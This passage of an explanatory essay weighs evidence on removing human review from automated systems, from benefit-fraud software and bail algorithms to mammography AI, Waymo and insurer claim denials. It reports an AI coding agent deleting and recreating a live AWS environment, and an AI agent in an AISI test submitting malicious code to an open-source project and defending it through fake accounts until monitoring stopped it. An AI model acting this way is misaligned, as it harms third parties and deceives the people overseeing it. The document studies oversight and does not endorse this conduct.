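
Instagram had no successful appeals because it had no appeals at all. YouTube made 161,000 reinstatements only because people were still checking removals, so the higher number doesn't show that its record was worse. A company that drops both prior approval and later review can mistake a lack of recorded errors for accuracy.

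Another reason YouTube gives for keeping reviewers is that their decisions train its software. Working without most of them for a few months may not have affected this training much. A permanent reduction could have, but these figures cover too short a period to show such an effect.

### The Amazon agent that rebuilt a live service

The Amazon case is the only one of the five in which an organisation lost a check on an AI coding agent. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to a Reuters summary carried by WIXX, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Months later, Brandwine described an agent making much the same choice when it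 had to upgrade a database.

A second person normally has to approve such changes, but nobody did this time. Employees told the newspaper, in an article reposted as *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was using them and gave them the same permissions. By default, Kiro also asks its user before acting, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

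Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

The two sides also disagree about whether it happened more than once. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper of at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages after engineers let an agent fix a problem without intervention. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. It had earlier said that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both replies could be true if that incident involved only internal systems.

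Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. That is a reason to have a second person review dangerous changes, whether a person or an AI proposes them. Amazon evidently agreed, because its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers use. The press reported a further sign-off rule for engineers in March 2026.

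This is consistent with Brandwine's case against approving every action. Peer review for production access puts a person at one rare and consequential point, where AWS itself recommends keeping people. The outage doesn't prove that a second engineer would have caught the mistake. A reviewer who saw a plan to delete a running service would probably have objected, but might have approved a vague request to "apply changes". Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

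The harm was also small. According to the same article, a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier was far more severe and forced many customers' websites and apps offline. The Cost Explorer incident mostly shows how a human check can disappear by accident, since by Amazon's account an engineer had more access than anyone had intended.

### The maintainer who refused the code

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several AI models on a cybersecurity challenge, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, whose maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

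Reuters (2026) traced the first warning about the code to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to work on. When he posted it on the project's page, the agent replied through two fake accounts that the code was harmless. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the code for security reasons.

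Open-source projects are well suited to this kind of check. A maintainer must accept a proposed change before it goes in, so the maintainer is in the loop. Anyone else can read the proposal and comment on it. Demir had no official role, but he could see the code and had time to think about it.

AISI had no comparable check on the agents. It had given them internet access, but nobody was specifically monitoring how they used it. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen and tightening its limits on internet access.

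The outcome is encouraging for people who want to keep human review, but a single success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such code. If a maintainer somewhere had accepted similar code, it might not have been discovered yet. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

The case also doesn't clearly show that people are better at this than AI. Demir was wavering when he asked a chatbot, which answered correctly even though it came from the same company as the model behind the attack. An AI reviewer might have rejected the code on its own. Demir's contribution was deciding to look in the first place and to keep objecting when two apparent experts told him he was wrong.

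### What would a person have caught?

These cases don't show how often removing a human check goes wrong, because a royal commission would not have investigated an agency that automated its decisions without trouble. Other organisations have got better results with less human judgement.

The technology was also simpler than today's. The district court said MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt relied on simple division. Both followed fixed rules, so they were free of the noise that critics dislike in human judgment, but they were consistently biased against claimants. A modern AI reviewer could read a claimant's explanation, which MiDAS couldn't, but neither scandal provides evidence on whether it would judge that explanation fairly.

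What they do offer is a way to separate mistakes in individual cases from mistakes in the rules. Michigan's records are the most useful for this. Partway through its review, the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the fraud findings that involved staff, and had reversed 47.5% of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons. For every 100 findings, they work out as follows, leaving out a few that a tribunal had sent back:

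| Why the agency reversed the finding | Per 100 findings | Could a careful caseworker have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 34 | Only by questioning the agency's policy |
| The claimant gave new information when contacted | 7 | Yes, by getting through to the claimant |
| Relevant information arrived after the decision | 4 | Only by waiting or reopening the case |
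| Nobody had been overpaid | 2 | Yes, by checking the figures |

Careful casework could have prevented roughly nine to thirteen of the 47 mistakes. Most of the others came from averaging income, as Robodebt did, but over a quarter instead of a year. Someone who earned money in January and claimed benefit in March could appear to have worked while claiming. The averaging counted as proof until the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

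Even among these 34, some claimants may have committed fraud. Once the averaging was no longer allowed, the agency dropped such a case unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often failed to do. Nobody could now prove fraud in the dropped cases, which is still a reason not to fine the claimants.

The agency gave no such breakdown for the 40,195 findings made by computer alone. A caseworker would probably have helped more in those cases, since a phone call could have revealed that the questionnaire had gone to an old address. But if staff had applied the rule that silence meant fraud, as seems to have happened in Cahoo's case, their review would have done little but delay the decision.

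People at several points in Robodebt could have stopped it but didn't. Tribunal members correctly ruled that averaging was wrong, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The rulings had no effect on the scheme because nobody with authority over it acted on them for three years.

Officials also had a chance to stop the scheme before it started. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled staff at another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The NACC (2026) concluded that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Keeping people in charge of a system's aims gives little protection if others withhold the relevant facts from them. A caseworker checking payslips could have spared many people a false debt, but could not have told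 the cabinet that the whole scheme was unlawful.

In each of these failures except Amazon's, removing staff also left much of the checking to the people affected, who were badly placed to do it. Claimants in Michigan had to answer a questionnaire that many never saw, and only about 3% of YouTube's removals led to an appeal. In the open-source project, by contrast, the code stayed out unless someone accepted it.

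An organisation can keep its software without letting unreviewed decisions count against people by default. YouTube did this in part when it stopped penalising channels for removals that nobody had reviewed. Michigan could have let MiDAS flag mismatches and send questionnaires, then passed the unanswered ones to staff instead of counting them as fraud. That would have cost money, and staff would still have made mistakes, but a claimant who had moved house would not have owed a penalty just because a letter went to the wrong address.

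## Where has less human judgement given better results?

Unlike Michigan's fraud software, some automated systems have done better than the people they replaced or advised. In one American city, 90% of bail judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone. Managers who often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner. In a Swedish trial, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Waymo's driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

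Only the bail study directly estimates what would happen if nobody could override the machine. The Swedish trial had at least one radiologist read every scan, and Waymo's figures compare its cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under human supervision.

### Do judges improve on a bail algorithm?

A bail judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

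It is hard to tell whether they were right, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases almost at random among judges on the same shift, and some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so their records show roughly how that whole group behaves. The economists used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest scores.

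An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The true share for the 69% estimate could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. A more sophisticated algorithm did better than 95% of the judges.

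This fits the older finding that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and it shows that experts can do worse even when they see the formula's answer. But these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The hearings generally lasted under five minutes. Judges with more time and information might override the algorithm more successfully.

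### What did the better judges know?

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show exactly which ones did, so the economists compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the rest. As a group, the rest beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points. They were no more experienced than the judges who very probably did worse, but former police officers were much less likely to be among them.

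The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. The economists built a formula to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. As with Goldberg's psychologists, the formula that imitated the weaker judges did better than the judges themselves. The better judges beat their formula, which suggests that they made good use of information it lacked.

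A survey of 28 of the judges suggests what that information was. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. Court records show that the better judges ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, and cash bail less often. Some of their advantage may therefore come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would.

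Irrelevant events affected the weaker judges more. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Fear of blame may also influence these decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame if they followed the recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime. But public pressure doesn't seem to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote,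 but misconduct hardly changed.

### Should managers overrule a hiring test?

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover was a serious problem, and the median worker who left had stayed only 99 days. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Sites adopted it at different times, so the economists could compare sites with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

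Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The economists counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over either. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7% less time.

These managers may have had good reasons for their exceptions. The data don't record job offers, so some exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. But higher-scoring applicants who were passed over for red ones and hired later stayed 12 to 14% longer than the red applicants hired first. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones and hired later stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. The economists also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, though they had data on output per hour for only about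 a quarter of the workers.

This evidence is less direct than the bail study's because managers at every company still had the final decision when the 25% improvement came. The economists also warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful when the job is complex or involves teamwork.

### Can AI replace one of two radiologists?

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this procedure or screening with AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the 7% of scans that scored 10, and one read nearly all the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans, and the radiologists had instructions to check these areas after reading the scan themselves.

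Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the interval cancers, which are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years:

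| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers matter because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although The Lancet's press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes it as a 12% reduction.

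The trial doesn't show that removing a radiologist improved detection, because it also gave the remaining radiologist AI help. That help may have outweighed the loss of a second reader.

The radiologists also prevented many false alarms. The AI flagged about 1% of scans as extremely risky, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for tests unless the flag was obviously wrong. They recalled only 39%. If the programme had automatically recalled every woman whose scan scored 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women instead of 1,110, and the trial's screening found no cancer in at least 3,400 of those 3,800. An AI working alone could use a stricter threshold, but the trial didn't test one. Gommers said the study doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still has to read each scan. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's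 *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Eye screening has gone further in removing human judgement. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes an AI that looks for diabetic eye disease without any clinician reading the images. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. In another trial, an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. An imperfect reading can be much better than none, so a system like this could be worth using even if a specialist would be more accurate. According to the paper, one drawback is that the AI no longer gets continual feedback from clinicians.

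### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Researchers compared the crashes Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator with police records of human drivers' crashes. NetChoice, a technology trade group, says the comparison uses data from the states where Waymo operates, adjusts for the type of road and vehicle, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Matching the location is important because, by Waymo's figures, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

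The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99%), according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. EVwire gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which we can work out approximate totals:

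| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. Three crashes are also too few to support a separate conclusion about deaths. The range for all injury crashes is much narrower, about 79% to 85%.

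Waymo calculated these newer figures itself and has an obvious interest in them. One likely error works against the company, though, because its cars detect even very minor contact, while people often don't report small collisions, as Waymo (2023) pointed out. This underreporting matters less for crashes that injure someone. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

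Waymo's remote staff can give a car guidance when its software can't confidently choose what to do, for example when something blocks the road, but the software still does all the driving. The crash figures don't show how much the cars' safety depends on this help.

Waymo's record also doesn't show whether a person watching from the driver's seat would make the car safer or more dangerous. Waymo removed the driver, whereas a developer who approves a coding agent's commands is checking the agent's work. The record is strong evidence that a machine can do a difficult job better than most people, but only indirect evidence about removing a supervisor.

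### What do these cases have in common?

In each of them, people largely agreed on the outcome they wanted, and somebody could count how often it happened. The machine did much the same task thousands of times in a fairly stable setting. People also kept some control:

| Case | Main outcome | When the result is known | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Defendant appears in court and has no new arrest | By the end of the case | Set the legal aim and made the decision |
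| Hiring | Worker stays in the job | Within months | Chose whom to hire |
| Mammograms | Cancer found early, few false alarms | Within about two years | Read every scan and decided on recalls |
| Driverless cars | Nobody is hurt | Usually at once | Chose where the cars run and advised them |

Michigan's fraud software also repeated a narrow task under fixed rules, and people could switch it off. But the off switch was much less useful because, for most of the software's 22 months of automatic decisions, nobody systematically checked whether the people it accused had committed fraud.

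AI agents only partly meet these conditions. Everyone at a company wants its payroll preserved, and a test can show whether a program runs. But a request to free up space on a server doesn't specify whose files matter, as Yang's test showed.

Feedback can also be slow, since an auditor may ask for a record two years after it was deleted. When a reviewer blocks a command, nobody learns what it would have done. The economists faced the same problem with jailed defendants. A company could borrow their solution by randomly assigning similar commands to strict and lenient reviewers, then comparing the results. It could do this safely only with commands whose effects it can undo.

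The setting also changes faster for agents, though even mammography isn't fully stable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British hospitals tried Google's mammography AI on current patients, the data differed enough from earlier data that the system's threshold needed resetting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* warns that a new programme can't assume it will get the average accuracy of past studies. A general agent may get a new kind of task every hour and a new underlying model every few months. An agent that sorts the same type of security alert all day is much closer to the cases where less human judgement has worked.

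Finally, a company can withdraw an agent, just as a hospital can go back to using two radiologists, but the company may not be able to undo everything the agent has done.

### Is a better score the same as better alignment?

On the roads, the crash rate is a nearly complete measure of how well a car serves human values. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all want fewer injuries, so a car that causes fewer serves those values better in the way that matters most. The crash rate leaves some things out, such as whether a stopped car blocks an ambulance.

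Cancer screening is less simple, because a programme that aimed only to raise sensitivity could make its patients worse off. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was the share of cancers that screening found, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. It was 80.5% with AI (338 out of 420) and 73.8% without. If the AI had found another 50 cancers that would never have caused harm, sensitivity would have risen to 82.6%, but 50 women would have faced needless treatment. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is some reassurance.

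In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a slightly riskier single parent to keep the family together would count as less accurate. The economists checked whether other aims could explain the judges' poor results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too. So the algorithm probably served this law better than most judges did. The economists say this comparison is much harder to make in sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims at once.

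Their method also leaves people to make one important value judgement, how many defendants to release, because it takes each judge's release rate as given. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 cases. If they had released all 100, the economists' estimate implies that the misconduct rate would have fallen to 14.7%, but the number of cases would have risen to about 15. Better prediction can't settle whether keeping 17 more people out of jail is worth one or two more missed hearings or arrests.

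## What else do people in the loop provide besides catching errors?

The studies of bail judges and radiologists score people by the mistakes they make or prevent, so they don't measure what else a person in the loop provides. A person can be held responsible for a decision, or refuse to carry it out. An institution that can't run without people also has a reason to treat them tolerably well.

Many people who are formally in the loop don't provide these things either. A doctor who signs fifty insurance denials in ten seconds puts their name on them but exercises very little judgement.

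### Who gets the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame even though they only partly controlled it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had to infer a crucial water level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A pipe involved in the accident had also had problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

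Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects that blaming them hid the decisions of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But inattention is a well-known problem with this kind of monitoring, and federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

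Holding someone responsible can compensate the victim and give people a reason to prevent the next accident. Blaming an operator with little money and little control does neither well. So Elish's argument partly supports dropping the human. A company that removes a powerless overseer can no longer blame that person for an accident, just as Waymo can't blame a driver when its cars have none.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

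Many US states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica described how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx system checks the test a patient has had against a list of conditions for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If the patient's condition isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial, and company doctors sign the denials in batches.

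According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

One patient, himself a physician, received a $350 bill after Cigna denied coverage for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

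If ProPublica's account is right, this is nominal oversight. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but they had neither the time nor the patient's file.

Cigna disputes the account in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients. It says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to members. Courthouse News reports that the judge let them proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Both sides were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, so the court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

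Cigna's PxDx software may have applied the company's policies correctly in most cases. The former executive who developed it said it just found claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If so, removing the doctors would have changed few outcomes. But patients who had been promised a doctor's judgement still wouldn't have received it, and a doctor's signature on the denial letter may have discouraged some of them from appealing. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

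Genuine review had also protected patients because it was expensive. Former executives said that processing a medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to examine it. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The slowness and cost that critics of human oversight usually count as defects had limited how often the company could deny claims.

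### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns governments against confusing a human's presence with human judgement. He calls oversight without the conditions for judgement "procedural theater".

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that such oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how governments should use algorithms:

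| What the policy emphasises | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made solely by a machine | 20 |
| Keeping officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 |
| Making human involvement "meaningful" | 7 |

None of the seven policies in the last group defines "meaningful" precisely. Green concludes from experiments on automation bias and overrides that people can't reliably do what the policies in any of the three groups require. An agency can still cite the human's involvement to defend an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend.

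Green's main example is a 2016 decision in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply, and judges' discretion is a poor remedy for them.

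Green argues that human oversight also helps leaders avoid blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use it bore more of the responsibility.

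These cases show officials using human oversight to justify an algorithm, but they don't show how many agencies would have given up the algorithm without that excuse. Green is generally pessimistic about overrides, but he notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening tool's errors. He also doesn't want governments to keep the algorithms and drop the people. He would make an agency justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before it could use either.

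Responsibility for the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is still disputed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says most of the dead were students. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly cites outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, analysts had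 noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't linked to the main database. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, while Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, a reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

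### The power to refuse

People in the loop can refuse, as well as catch errors where a system does something its owner doesn't want. Refusal is most valuable when the owner wants something wrong and the system is doing exactly as the owner wants.

Most refusals to follow a rule are small. Green describes how judges, teachers and benefit officers have to treat everyone by the same rules but also respond to individual circumstances. Rules can't anticipate every case, so these officials sometimes bend them. Before Michigan automated its decisions about benefit fraud, staff did something like this when they hesitated to accuse claimants.

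A much graver example is the My Lai massacre of March 1968, when American soldiers in Vietnam killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot with orders to support the soldiers, landed between them and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He then arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers to safety and reported the killings to his superiors. An uncrewed helicopter would have protected the villagers only if somebody had designed it to.

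But the soldiers who did the killing were in the loop too, and each could have refused. The historian Christopher Browning gives a bleaker example in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 a German police battalion received orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Its commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at first. Others dropped out later, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

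Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Green cites research in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Judges who followed the score would have avoided that difference, though the score itself might have been biased.

So nobody should count on any one person to refuse. The protection comes mainly from needing many people. Suppose an unlawful order requires the help of 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one refuses is:

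1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If copies of one AI model did all 20 jobs, the chance could stay close to 5%, because the copies would probably all decide the same way. But people under the same pressure also tend to act alike, as the battalion did. One refusal rarely stops an operation if the commander can send someone else. Thompson could do so much because he had a helicopter, an armed crew and a radio.

An AI system can also refuse. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a model might do so more consistently than frightened or obedient soldiers. But whoever controls the model can change what it refuses in every copy at once. A government that wanted more obedient human soldiers would have to persuade, threaten or replace them, which takes longer and is harder to hide.

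### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The power to refuse can also matter when nobody uses it. A government that knows its police might not fire on a crowd has a reason to avoid giving the order. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this idea to society as a whole. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People influence economies, governments and culture directly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight.
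2. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, competition pushes companies and governments to use it in place of people. Those that hold back risk falling behind.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. People's direct influence may weaken too, since someone without a wage has less to spend.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that earn their money with AI can use it to influence politics, for instance, and new laws can then speed up the replacement of people.
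5. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and passed every review, so catching more errors wouldn't prevent it.

Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain made an earlier version of the argument in *Keep humans in the loop*. They start from situations in which everyone chooses sensibly but all end up worse off. For example, countries may keep cutting taxes to attract rich people and their businesses, until every country has lower taxes than it wants. They argue that the people inside such systems limit the damage because they care about one another, as when a worker objects to something dangerous and a manager listens. If an army replaces soldiers with machines, what it does depends less on whether people are willing to take part.

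They therefore want more caution about automating jobs that bring many people into contact than about solitary work such as data entry. In war, they consider remote-controlled drones preferable to fully autonomous ones, even for someone who dislikes both. A commenter on the article suggests asking which tasks to automate, rather than which roles. An AI could then do much of a benefits officer's paperwork while the officer kept the discretion to help someone in an unusual situation.

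The two versions rely on different mechanisms and can lead to different conclusions. If empathy between colleagues and customers is what matters, replacing a million data-entry clerks does little harm. But those clerks also lose their wages and their ability to strike, which matters a great deal if institutions serve people because the institutions need them.

### How strong is the argument?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kulveit and his co-authors that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wanted. Voters and owners could then ask loyal AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence and help them keep it. He was more worried that a small group of people would use AI to seize power.

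Good advice might not be enough, though. Every country in a race to cut taxes can know where the race is heading and still be unable to stop it alone. And loyal advisers help most if the people they advise still have money or votes.

Another objection is that, historically, being needed often hasn't protected people. Slave economies depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe, serfdom declined in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the difference depended largely on how well peasants could organise against their lords. If he was right, employers' need for workers isn't enough to protect them, and workers are safer when they can withhold their labour.

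Governments also sometimes support people without needing their work. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work, though pensioners vote and many have children who work and vote.

Countries that live off oil may be the closest existing test. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government with enough oil money needs less tax from its citizens, much as a future government might live off taxes on AI companies. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and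 it remains one.

This evidence is mixed, and it may understate the danger because even oil states need people as soldiers, officials and engineers. Better evidence could come from comparing places as they automate. The argument would look stronger if governments became less responsive to ordinary voters after automation, in places where taxes on wages had shrunk as a share of revenue. If voters in the most automated places kept their influence and won a share of the new wealth, that would count against it. But the predicted decline is slow, so a few good years wouldn't refute the argument.

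If the argument is right, it mainly supports keeping people in armies, police forces and public offices, where many of them could refuse at the same time. It gives little reason to keep a developer who approves an agent's commands, because the company could quickly replace that developer, who therefore has almost no bargaining power.

### What do the 2026 calls for human control ask for?

In autumn 2026 a technology company, a head of government and the head of an AI developer each called for humans to keep control of AI. Most of their proposals concern the power to stop and direct AI systems, which would still allow agents to take many individual actions without approval.

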